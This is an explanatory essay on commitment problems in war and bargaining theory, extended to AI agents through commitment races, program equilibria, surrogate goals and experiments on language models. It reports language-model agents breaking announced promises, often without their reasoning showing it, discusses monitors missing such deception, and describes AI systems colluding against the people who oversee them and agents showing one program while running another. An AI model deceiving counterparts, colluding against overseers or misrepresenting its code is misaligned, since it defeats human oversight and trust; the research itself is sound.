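The theory of commitment problems owes much to research on war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when fighting destroys value they could have shared. Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, that A would win a war with probability 0.6, and that each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so both prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7. Such a range exists whenever fighting destroys value and neither side enjoys risk. An explanation of war therefore has to show what keeps the states from reaching one of these divisions or from sticking to it. Opposed interests and the lack of a world government to restrain them are not enough to explain this.

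Fearon found three possible explanations. One is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and Japan would have been less likely to win if it had revealed how it planned to do so.

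A second explanation is that the parties cannot credibly commit to a settlement. The third is that they cannot divide what they are fighting over, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon considered the third explanation logically possible but less convincing, because states can usually make side payments, link issues or take turns.

Powell (2006) argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the parties have a deal they both prefer to war even when the stakes are indivisible, because they can hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. Clifton's version of the argument uses a war simulator that both sides trust. If a territory is worth 10 to each side, A's chance of winning is 0.6, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 2, then war gives A 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 on average and gives B 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2. Awarding the whole territory by a simulated fight gives them 6 and 4 on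 average, so each gets 2 more than from a real war.

Whoever loses the draw would rather fight than accept the result. If A loses, it gets 0 by accepting and 4 on average by starting a real war. If B loses, it gets 0 by accepting and 2 on average by fighting. A divisible territory would avoid this problem, because a 6–4 split gives each side 2 more than war would and needs no enforcement. Powell therefore reclassifies indivisibility as a commitment problem. He compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves the cost of going to court only if it binds the losing party.

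### When power is about to shift

Commitment can fail even when the prize is divisible and there is no private information. Suppose a prize worth 1 is at stake today and another tomorrow. Agent A would win a war against agent B with probability 0.8 today but only 0.4 tomorrow. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner of a war today gets both prizes.

War today is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to A and 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. To avoid war, B can offer A all of today's prize, which is worth 1. But tomorrow, a war over the remaining prize would be worth only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to A, so B will offer 0.3 and A will accept. A can foresee that peace would give it only 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, less than the 1.5 it expects from war today, so it attacks.

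| | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War today | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| The most that B can credibly offer A: 1 today, 0.3 tomorrow | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2 |
| A binding deal: A gets 1 today, 0.6 tomorrow | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |

Both sides prefer the binding deal to war. But tomorrow, B can gain 0.3 by giving A only 0.3 instead of the promised 0.6. A has reason to distrust B even if B is not greedy or dishonest, because both sides can see B's incentive in the payoffs. Fearon stresses that the declining side in such a case attacks to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept, not because it fears a later attack.

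Raising the cost of war does little to prevent it here. A attacks at any cost below 0.6 per side, even though a cost of 0.5 per side would destroy half of the total value. A higher cost makes war less attractive to A today, but it also reduces what B must offer A tomorrow. The speed of the shift matters more. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.7, B could credibly offer up to 1 today and 0.6 tomorrow, and A would have no reason to attack.

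The result also depends on who makes the offers. In Fearon's model the rising side makes them, which is why A gets only 0.3 tomorrow. In Powell's version the declining side makes them. A could then demand 0.5 tomorrow, since war would give B only 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and peace would be worth 1.5 to A, the same as war. Powell's general condition is that peace fails, whoever makes the offers, if the increase in what the rising side can secure by fighting exceeds the value that a war would destroy. Here B can secure 0.3 today and 0.5 tomorrow, an increase of 0.2, and war destroys 0.2, so any larger shift would rule out peace.

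Powell finds the same mechanism in two other commitment problems that Fearon described. In one, each side gains an advantage by striking first. Suppose that whoever attacks first wins a prize of 1 with probability 0.7, and each side again loses 0.1 by fighting. Each side then needs a share of at least 0.6 to hold back, but those shares add up to 1.2, which is more than the whole prize. Repetition doesn't help if the victim of a first strike is no longer there to retaliate.

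In the other case, the concession itself shifts power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more. The side gaining power can sometimes solve such problems by giving up a source of its new strength, which is how Fearon interprets the old diplomatic practice of territorial compensation.

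Real wars rarely have a single cause. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, but Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war and did not cause the war by itself.

### AI as the rising power

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies this model to a possible conflict between humanity and AI systems that reason strategically, have roughly human-level power and have goals that conflict with human ones. Goldstein expects humanity to be the declining side because AI improves predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gains abilities suddenly, and may come to speed up its own improvement. AI systems could promise to share resources later, but humans would have little reason to believe them.

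Some of the bargains would themselves shift power, as ceding the Finnish islands might have done. Accepting an off-switch would weaken the AI systems, while being allowed to improve themselves would strengthen them, if only slightly when the permission is limited. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities, which would slow the change that makes a bargain unstable. But the cap is itself a commitment that someone would have to verify and enforce.

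The argument depends on changes in the probability of winning a conflict, and Goldstein acknowledges that there is no obvious way to convert between these and changes in test scores. The size of the shift is therefore hard to estimate, and the two sides may disagree about it, which adds an information problem to the commitment problem. Goldstein also cites later work by Fearon arguing that rational parties may be able to keep bargaining when power changes continuously. If so, steady progress, even if it went very far, would be less dangerous than a sudden jump.

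The same reasoning applies to states competing to build AI. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops artificial superintelligence. Here the declining side is the state falling behind, and the argument does not require the AI to have goals of its own.

### Experiments with people

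Most wars involve both a commitment problem and private information, so it is hard to separate their effects using historical cases. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, isolated them in the laboratory with human subjects. The commitment problem sharply increased how often subjects fought, while private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. This supports the claim that full information is not enough to prevent fighting if neither side can rely on the terms holding later.

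*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested a game much like the example above. A rising player offered a division in each of two stages, and a declining player accepted or fought. In the main version, war was the only subgame perfect outcome. In another version, the rising player could bind itself to its second offer, which should have produced peace every time. Binding offers reduced fighting, but by much less than the theory predicts.

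Free conversation before the game also made war less likely, as did playing repeatedly with the same partner. Very high costs of fighting almost eliminated wars when the first offer was large enough. These effects are mostly in the direction the theory predicts. The exception is conversation, which should not help a player who already knows that the other will renege. People evidently trust some promises that nothing enforces. Abbink and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a coin flip that the players were free to ignore may have reduced conflict, although Powell's argument implies that the loser should ignore it.

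### Do language-model agents keep their word?

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on the same kind of choice. The researchers assigned each model a public announcement in one of six games, showed it what the other players had announced, and let it choose its action privately, with no penalty for breaking its promise. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average.

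The models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when doing so would benefit them without hurting the group, compared with 38.4% when it would benefit them at the group's expense. This may show some restraint, because the prompts told the models to maximise their own payout. But the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games, so differences between the games may explain part of the gap. In most cases of promise-breaking, the model's written reasoning showed little or no awareness that it was breaking its word. A monitor that searches for explicit plans to deceive could therefore miss many broken promises.

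A model may be less likely to keep a promise it was assigned than one it made itself. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five agents that wrote their own announcements over ten rounds. No model consistently kept or broke its announcements. The rate of broken announcements ranged from 0% for Claude, in a game where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward, to 98.6% for Llama, in a game about going to a bar that is only fun when it isn't crowded.

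An agent can also break its announcement by cooperating. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. Ordering the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 1.20 to that diner's share of the bill, so it is the dominant action. Everyone gets 2 if all order it, but 3 if all order the cheap one. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements and got 2 each. Llama agents broke 98.4% and averaged 2.99, because they kept announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one.

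Repetition improved honesty in some cases. All the Claude agents broke their announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6% did in the second, and the rate then stayed between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2 agents broke at least 90% of theirs throughout the same game. In games with mixed models, some agents treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk, which produced payoff gaps that lasted all ten rounds. Agents from different developers may therefore disagree about whether they have made a commitment.

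Some promises fail because the agent is unable to keep them, which the threat game leaves out. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines language-model agents that promise things they have no means of doing in their deployment, such as tasks that depend on a memory or tool they lack. Neither a good reputation nor a fine would enable such an agent to keep its promise, because it already lacks the means when it makes the promise.

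These experiments tested what agents do after a promise, so they do not show whether a language model would carry out a costly threat after its target has refused.

### Commitment races

A reliable commitment device would solve the shifting-power problem, because B could bind itself to give A 0.6 tomorrow. But agents can also use such devices to bind themselves to incompatible demands. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver's best response is to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

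Clifton warns that when AI systems or their overseers bargain, each side could have an incentive to be the first to commit to carrying out a threat unless it gets its way. He credits the idea to Daniel Kokotajlo, who called it a **commitment race**. A side that waits to learn what the other has done may commit second. Each side therefore has a reason to commit with little information, and such commitments are the most likely to clash.

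Better monitoring could help or hurt. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before the rival finishes it. But transparency also makes such commitments more attractive, because a driver in a game of Chicken benefits from throwing out the steering wheel only if the other driver can see it.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* accepts that when one agent clearly commits first, the second will give way, since it gains nothing by refusing. The risk of failing to reach a deal is greatest when both agents commit at nearly the same time or cannot see each other's commitments. An agent may also have committed earlier to rejecting unfair offers, to discourage others from exploiting it. It could have acquired this policy in training, by imitating people, or because its developers joined a commitment race.

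Another objection is that real conflicts, unlike a single crash, let the parties fight a little, learn something and resume bargaining. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments may leave no second chance, and that private information would make bargaining harder. This shows that a catastrophic race is possible, but not how likely it is. That depends on how quickly agents can commit, whether others can verify the commitments, and whether anyone can undo them.

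### Careful commitments

Suppose two agents want a prize worth 1. If neither commits to a threat, they share it equally. If only one commits, it takes the whole prize. If both commit to demanding everything, they carry out their threats and each gets −1. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent demands the whole prize with probability 1/3, so both carry out their threats in 1/9 of cases, and each gets 1/3 on average. As a remedy, Clifton proposes making the commitments conditional.

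A **careful commitment** binds an agent to carry out its threat only if its counterpart rejects a specified split. If both agents commit to an even split, each gets 0.5, which is better than the 1/3 each gets in the original game. An agent that demanded the whole prize from a careful counterpart would set off both threats and get −1, so the threats now deter that demand. Any other split that gives each agent more than 1/3 would also improve on the original game. Clifton suggests choosing among these splits with a standard formula such as the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

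The agents can still disagree about what is fair. If one agent's formula gives it 0.55 and the other's gives it 0.5, their claims total 1.05 and both threats take effect. Slightly different estimates of each other's payoffs could have the same result. Clifton calls the mechanism brittle for these reasons. The comparison with 1/3 is also questionable, because it assumes that both agents expect the mixed equilibrium. An agent that is almost sure its counterpart will yield expects nearly the whole prize, which is more than any careful commitment can offer it.

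Agents could more robustly commit to a negotiation with several rounds of offers than to a single split, but they would still have to agree on the rules, and different rules favour different agents. Sufficiently reasonable agents might settle this by discussion. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that training will reliably produce such agents, and thinks developers are better placed to agree beforehand on compatible systems. Developers know less about which arrangement would favour them, so they have less to fight over, and they can all see the benefit of avoiding conflict. In a close race, however, each developer may have to finalise its system's design before it sees what the others have chosen.

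## What changes when agents can be read, copied or rewritten?

Game theory usually treats its players as people or states that cannot look inside one another, that decide separately, and whose goals stay the same. Software agents can break all three assumptions, whatever their architecture. A developer can publish an agent's code, two owners can run the same agent, and an owner can change an agent's goals before a negotiation.

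Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, argue that game theory needs new foundations for agents that can be read, copied or rewritten. They begin with an example in which well-aligned agents still fail. Two AI agents each provide part of a service, with a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as its worse part. People care only about the quality of the service. Each agent's payoff is that quality, plus 4 if its own part is the worse one, or plus 2 if the parts are equally good. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10. At every level above 0, an agent gains by going one lower than the other, as in the Traveler's Dilemma, so in the only equilibrium both provide quality 0. With a fine enough scale of qualities, this happens even when the bonuses are very small.

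### Reading the other agent's code

Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to give away. Both value climate donations at 2 units per dollar, whoever gives them. Each values cleaning up its own town at 3 units per dollar and, let us suppose, cleaning up the other town at nothing. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units. If both give locally, each gets 30,000. If only one gives locally, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000. Subtracting 20,000 from each payoff and counting in units of 10,000 gives this Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating means giving to the climate:

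| | Second fund cooperates | Second fund defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First fund cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First fund defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose each fund submits a program that can read the other fund's program before it acts. This is a **program game**, and a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs is a **program equilibrium**. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004 with a very short program:

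1. Take the source code of both programs as input.
2. If the two are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

If both funds submit this program, line 2 applies and each gets 2. If one fund submits anything else, line 3 makes the other fund's program defect, so the fund that switched gets at most 1. Neither fund gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, even though the funds play only once and no court enforces an agreement. Defection no longer dominates because a fund that replaces its program also changes what the other program does.

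This equilibrium is brittle. An extra space or a renamed variable triggers line 3, even if the two programs would always act alike. The funds' programs would probably differ anyway, because each needs code for its own causes.

A more robust program checks what its counterpart will do instead of how its code is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

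DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit on proof length is high enough. This is harder to see, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. A version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. It applies when a proof system can show that a statement is true if it has a proof. The system can then prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both copies cooperate". One can show from the code that if this statement has a short enough proof, both copies will find it and cooperate. The theorem then implies that such a proof exists, so both copies find it and cooperate.

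Proofs of this kind are hard to get for ordinary programs. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly.

Another approach is to run the other program and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld solved this in 2019 by adding a little randomness. His program cooperates with a probability of, say, 1%, and otherwise simulates its counterpart and copies the result. Against itself, it produces a chain of simulations that has a 1% chance of stopping at each level, so the chain ends with probability 1 and is about 100 programs long on average. The last program cooperates and every program above it copies that, so both players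 cooperate.

A fund gains nothing by switching away from this program either. If it always defects against the program, it gets 3 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise, or 1.02 on average, compared with 2 for cooperating. Partial defection also leaves it worse off, because each percentage point by which it reduces its own cooperation gains it 0.01 but makes the other program cooperate 0.99 percentage points less often, which loses it 0.0198. The two funds' programs don't need to share any code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) extends the analysis to games with more players, where each player's program can have its own probability of stopping.

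### Too many equilibria, and code that may not be in control

Programs can support many outcomes besides equal cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the general result, known as a folk theorem, that program equilibria can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could guarantee itself. In the funds' game, each fund can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Suppose the first fund's program cooperates half the time, the second fund's program always cooperates, and each defects if the other fund uses a different program. The first fund then gets 2.5 on average and the second gets 1. This is an equilibrium because a fund that switched programs would face defection and get at most 1.

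Readable code thus turns a game with one bad equilibrium into a bargaining problem with many possible deals. If one fund submits a program written for the lopsided deal and the other submits one written for the equal deal, the programs don't match and both defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld therefore regard equilibrium selection as a central problem for AI agents. They note that standard learning algorithms have tended to learn mutual defection in program games, even though better equilibria exist.

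All of these results assume that the code a player shows is the code it runs. Clifton gives the example of two robots that read each other's programs and then each press a button. If nothing guarantees that a robot's program controls its finger, the program it shows is only an unenforced promise. The robot can display Tennenholtz's program and press "defect", which gets it 3 and its trusting counterpart 0. Clifton suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let one party prove a statement without revealing anything else, might help. An owner might be able to use them to prove a fact about its agent without publishing the agent.

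Real agents will often know something about each other without being able to read everything. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities over the programs it might be facing. The model becomes the ordinary program game with full information and the original Prisoner's Dilemma with none. In their simulations, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could support and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs became more common. They treat this as a warning, because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another, and cooperation between those systems means collusion against the people they work for.

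### Can language models play these games?

To respond to another agent's code, an agent has to understand it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84.2% when they scrambled all the names in the code. This accuracy is useful but far from the certainty that DupocBot requires.

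The researchers then had agents built on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other and revise them over ten rounds. They told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents mostly settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Much of their cooperation therefore came from reacting to past behaviour, which does not require readable code.

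Glass used a one-shot game with strategies written in plain English instead of code. One player, the dictator, saw the recipient's written strategy and then either split a sum equally or kept it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided which choice the dictator's strategy implied. In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared only with recipients that would share with it. "Always take" finished last and "always share" finished second to last. The result did not depend much on which model judged the strategies, as GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 78.

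Judgement is more forgiving than a test for identical text, since a paraphrased strategy still works. But when two copies of the winning strategy meet, "share if the other would share" is consistent with both sharing and both taking. The judge chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the arena rather than the strategy. The judge also carried out every decision, so no player could show one strategy and follow another. The tournament therefore supports the theory of conditional cooperation under conditions that remove two of its main difficulties, equilibrium selection and verification.

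### Copies of the same agent

Agents may have evidence about each other's choices without reading any code. If two owners use the same AI system, copies of it may face each other, and they will tend to decide alike. Agents from different developers can also be similar. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* reports that, in tests of more than 350 language models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

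Suppose two such agents play the funds' Prisoner's Dilemma once, and whatever one does, the other does the same with probability q. An agent that cooperates gets 2 if they match and 0 if they don't, so it averages 2q. An agent that defects gets 1 if they match and 3 if they don't, so it averages q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q. Cooperating has the higher average payoff if 2q > 3 − 2q, or q > 0.75.

| Probability of matching (q) | Average payoff given cooperation | Average payoff given defection |
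|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the general game, the threshold is (T − S) / (T − S + R − P), which equals 3/4 here. It falls as the benefit of mutual cooperation grows.

**Evidential decision theory** recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome, so it favours cooperation when q exceeds 0.75. **Causal decision theory** counts only what an action causes. The agent cannot affect the copy's choice, and defecting gives the agent 1 more than cooperating whatever the copy does, so causal decision theory recommends defection at every q, even against an exact copy.

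Causal and evidential reasoners can agree on the payoffs and on q. Two evidential reasoners that are exact copies get 2 each, while two causal reasoners get 1 each. A defender of causal reasoning can answer that either evidential reasoner would have got 3 by defecting, given what its copy actually did. A defender of evidential reasoning can reply that if an agent were disposed to defect, its copy would have defected too. Philosophers have argued about this since Robert Nozick drew attention to it in 1969. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that the debate gives little guidance on how to build an agent that reasons either way.

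The dispute matters less to a developer who decides how all copies will behave. The developer's decision causes each copy's choice, so causal reasoning also supports programming the copies to cooperate with each other.

Copies raise a further problem if one player can simulate the other before acting. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's example, the first player can send $10 to the second, who receives $30 and may return some of it. In the standard analysis, the second player would return nothing, so the first sends nothing. But the outcome can change if the first player simulates the second and sends the money only if the simulation returns $15. An agent that has just received $30 cannot tell whether it is the simulation. If it is, returning $15 leads to a real transfer from which the real agent keeps $15, and if it isn't, it loses the $15 it returns. An agent that cares only about real money should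 therefore return $15 if it thinks it is more likely than not to be the simulation, even by causal reasoning. Philosophers disagree about how an agent should calculate that probability.

### What models do when they face copies

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar their counterpart's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%. The game had the same payoffs as the funds' game, and the models were instructed to maximise their own points. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With the similarity scores, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate,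 and never cooperated above that.

Kundu and colleagues derive a threshold of 50% rather than 75% because they define similarity differently. For them, it is the probability that the counterpart will change its strategy along with the agent rather than keep its original one. Starting from mutual defection, an agent that switches to cooperation gets 2 if its counterpart also switches and 0 if it doesn't. The agent gets 1 if it keeps defecting, so switching is better when similarity is above 50%. The 75% threshold is based on the assumption that a counterpart that doesn't match the agent does the opposite, which makes defection more tempting. The models' written reasoning was most often based on the assumption that a counterpart that didn't match would defect, though a few examples were based on it taking the opposite action.

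The models also responded to the payoffs roughly as this theory predicts. When the researchers added 3 points to a player's payoff whenever its counterpart cooperated, the theoretical threshold fell to 20%. Three of the five models tested then cooperated nearly always once similarity reached a level between 10% and 30%. They mostly reasoned about their own payoff and rarely about the total, so they seem to have cooperated for evidential reasons rather than out of generosity.

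A fabricated similarity score could lead an agent that cooperates with similar counterparts to cooperate with one that plans to defect. In some prompts, the similarity score was based on comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which can't help predict how a counterpart will play. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%.

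Whether a model cooperates may depend less on whether its counterpart is the same model than on whether the two are expected to act alike. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy.

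Acting alike is harmful when a task requires different actions. If two agents must go through different doors and both reason their way to the left one, they collide every time, while two that toss coins collide only half the time. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single-round games without communication, telling them only that their counterpart was running the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. Most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but several smaller models scored below −0.5 in games that reward choosing different actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash did well in nearly all the two-player games, so copies can sometimes find a way to differ. The scores compare models with an equilibrium, not with their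 own play against strangers, so they do not show how much knowing about the copy changed the results.

### Rewriting an agent's goals

An owner who can rewrite an agent can change the game before it starts, for example by removing some of the agent's options. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe **disarmament**, in which players take turns verifiably giving up possible actions, each to get the other to continue. An AI agent might add code that caps its probability of defecting at 90%, wait for its counterpart to do the same, and then lower the cap further. Neither side has to give up everything first. But the order and size of the steps matter, because both sides must prefer continuing to stopping at every point, and in some games no sequence of steps meets this condition.

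Another way is to give the agent a **surrogate goal**, something it treats as valuable so that threats will be aimed at it, even though the agent's owner does not care about it. Suppose a company's agent reacts to a threat to delete a worthless file exactly as it would to a threat to delete the company's customer database. If someone threatens the file and carries out the threat because the agent does not give in, the company loses only that file.

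Clifton adds a surrogate goal to the earlier threat game, in a version where a Threatener that makes a threat also commits to carrying it out if the Target refuses. If the Threatener expects the Target to give in, while the Target expects its readiness to refuse to deter any threat, the Threatener threatens, the Target refuses, and both lose. In the new game, a representative with a surrogate goal acts for the Target. Each cell gives the payoffs of the Target, the representative and the Threatener, in that order:

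| | Threaten true goal | Threaten surrogate goal | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Representative gives in** | −5, −5, 5 | −5, −5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Representative refuses** | −10, −10, −2 | 0, −10, −1.9 | 0, 0, 0 |

Without the middle column, this is the original game. The Threatener gets 5 from either threat if the representative gives in, but loses slightly less by carrying out the threat against the surrogate goal, so it has no reason to threaten the true goal. The representative regards both threats as equally bad, so it should give in equally often.

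If the Target's representative refuses 20% of the time, the Target loses an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 when threats are against its true goal, and 4 when they are against the surrogate goal. The Threatener's average gain rises slightly, from 3.6 to 3.62. The Target still loses 5 when its representative gives in, so the surrogate goal limits the damage from failed threats but does not stop extortion. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which tries to build this behaviour into language-model agents, notes that a surrogate goal, unlike a commitment never to give in, does not harm the other side.

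### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised this idea in 2022. A **safe Pareto improvement** is a change to the players' instructions that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, however they would otherwise have played. This can be checked outcome by outcome, whereas showing an improvement on average might require a forecast of how often the representative will refuse. If there would have been no threat, or a threat and a concession, the payoffs stay the same. If there would have been a threat and a refusal, they improve from −10 and −2 to 0 and −1.9. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) is about finding such improvements without first settling which equilibrium the players would reach.

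The guarantee depends on the agents playing the new game as they would have played the old one. They may not, because the Threatener loses slightly less from a refusal in the new game. If it loses 2, it gains on average by threatening when the chance of refusal is below 5/7, or about 71.4%. If it loses 1.9, that limit rises to about 72.5%. When the chance of refusal is between the two limits, the surrogate goal leads the Threatener to make a threat it would not otherwise have made.

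*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to programs that renegotiate. The programs first compute what their default versions would do and then, if the result is wasteful, switch to an outcome better for both. In the earlier data-standards example, both firms got 0 if each agent insisted on its preferred standard. Renegotiating programs could replace that result with the half-and-half mix, which gives the firms 3 and 1.5, and leave every other outcome unchanged.

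Neither firm can lose by this if the default programs stay fixed, but the owners may then choose different defaults. Once a clash leads to 3 and 1.5, insisting is better for each firm whether its counterpart insists or is flexible, so both will insist and always end up with the fallback. This is efficient, but the fallback now determines how the firms divide the gains, and they can disagree about what it should be.

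### Credibility and repeated surrogates

A surrogate goal works only if the Threatener believes the Target's representative will act on it. In the table, once the Threatener has threatened the surrogate goal, the Target loses 5 if its representative gives in and nothing if it refuses. The Target would therefore like its representative to ignore the surrogate goal. A Threatener that suspects this will threaten the true goal instead. The Target has to show that its representative will act on the surrogate goal, which is the robots' button problem again. Clifton adds that advanced AI systems are unlikely to have goals that others can easily identify, so the systems may have to demonstrate their goals through their actions, possibly in ways that set back their real goals.

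Clifton's other objection is that the reasoning may repeat. An agent that cares about its surrogate goal has a reason to protect it with a second surrogate, and then a third. Each new one must be slightly more attractive to threaten than the last. If each reduces the Threatener's loss from carrying out a threat by 0.1, as the first one does, that loss reaches zero after 20 surrogates. The Threatener then expects to gain from threatening if there is any chance that the representative will give in, and the Target may end up giving away far more than with a single surrogate goal.

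## Can conflict be unavoidable under every bargaining procedure?

Many of the results so far depend on who moves when. In the shifting-power example, war was certain when the rising side made the offers but avoidable when the declining side made them. AI agents also negotiate under different rules. The road agents announced their claims simultaneously, while the supply-chain agents took turns. An analyst who doesn't know which rules future agents will use needs results that hold under all of them.

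Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, describe the same difficulty in research on war. A crisis has no natural order of moves, unlike an election, in which candidates declare, campaign and then face the voters. It is unclear who may make proposals, whether a state can attack after the other side has accepted its terms, or when a mediator might step in. Researchers have made different choices about how to model crises and have reached different conclusions as a result. For example, the standard model of alternating offers does not let a state attack in a round in which it makes a proposal, and peaceful equilibria appear once the model allows such attacks.

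In *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games*, Banks (1990) looked for "game-free" results, which hold in every equilibrium of every bargaining procedure. In his model, one party has private information about what it would gain from war. If it would gain more, it gets a better peaceful settlement but also faces a higher risk of war, whatever the order of moves. Fey and Ramsay extended the method to cases in which both parties have private information.

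### The revelation principle

There are infinitely many bargaining procedures, but the **revelation principle** makes it unnecessary to check them one by one. A party's private information, such as its strength, is called its **type**. For any equilibrium of any procedure, we can imagine a trusted machine that asks each party for its type and then plays that type's equilibrium strategy on its behalf. A party that lies to the machine gets what it would have got by behaving like another type in the original procedure, which was not worth doing in equilibrium. Honest reports are therefore an equilibrium and lead to the same outcome as the original procedure.

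The machine is useful even if nobody builds it, because if no scheme based on honest reports can guarantee peace, then no bargaining procedure can.

Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with a short game, to which the numbers here are added. Country B holds a prize worth 1, and country A can challenge it. B then gives up the prize or resists, and if B resists, A backs down or fights. Each would win a war with probability 0.5. Each has a private cost of fighting, which is either 0.1 or 2 with equal probability. In one equilibrium, A always challenges, B resists only if its cost is low, and A then fights only if its own cost is low. The machine's version of this equilibrium fits in a small table:

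| | B reports a low cost | B reports a high cost |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports a low cost** | War | A gets the prize |
| **A reports a high cost** | B keeps the prize | A gets the prize |

If A's cost is low, an honest report leads to war half the time (worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4) and to the prize half the time, for an average of 0.7, whereas claiming a high cost would give A 0.5. If A's cost is high, A gets 0.5 by reporting it honestly and −0.25 by lying, because it would sometimes have to fight a war whose cost exceeds its expected gain. B has no reason to lie either. A procedure with a hundred rounds of offers would reduce to a table of the same size, as long as each party still had two types.

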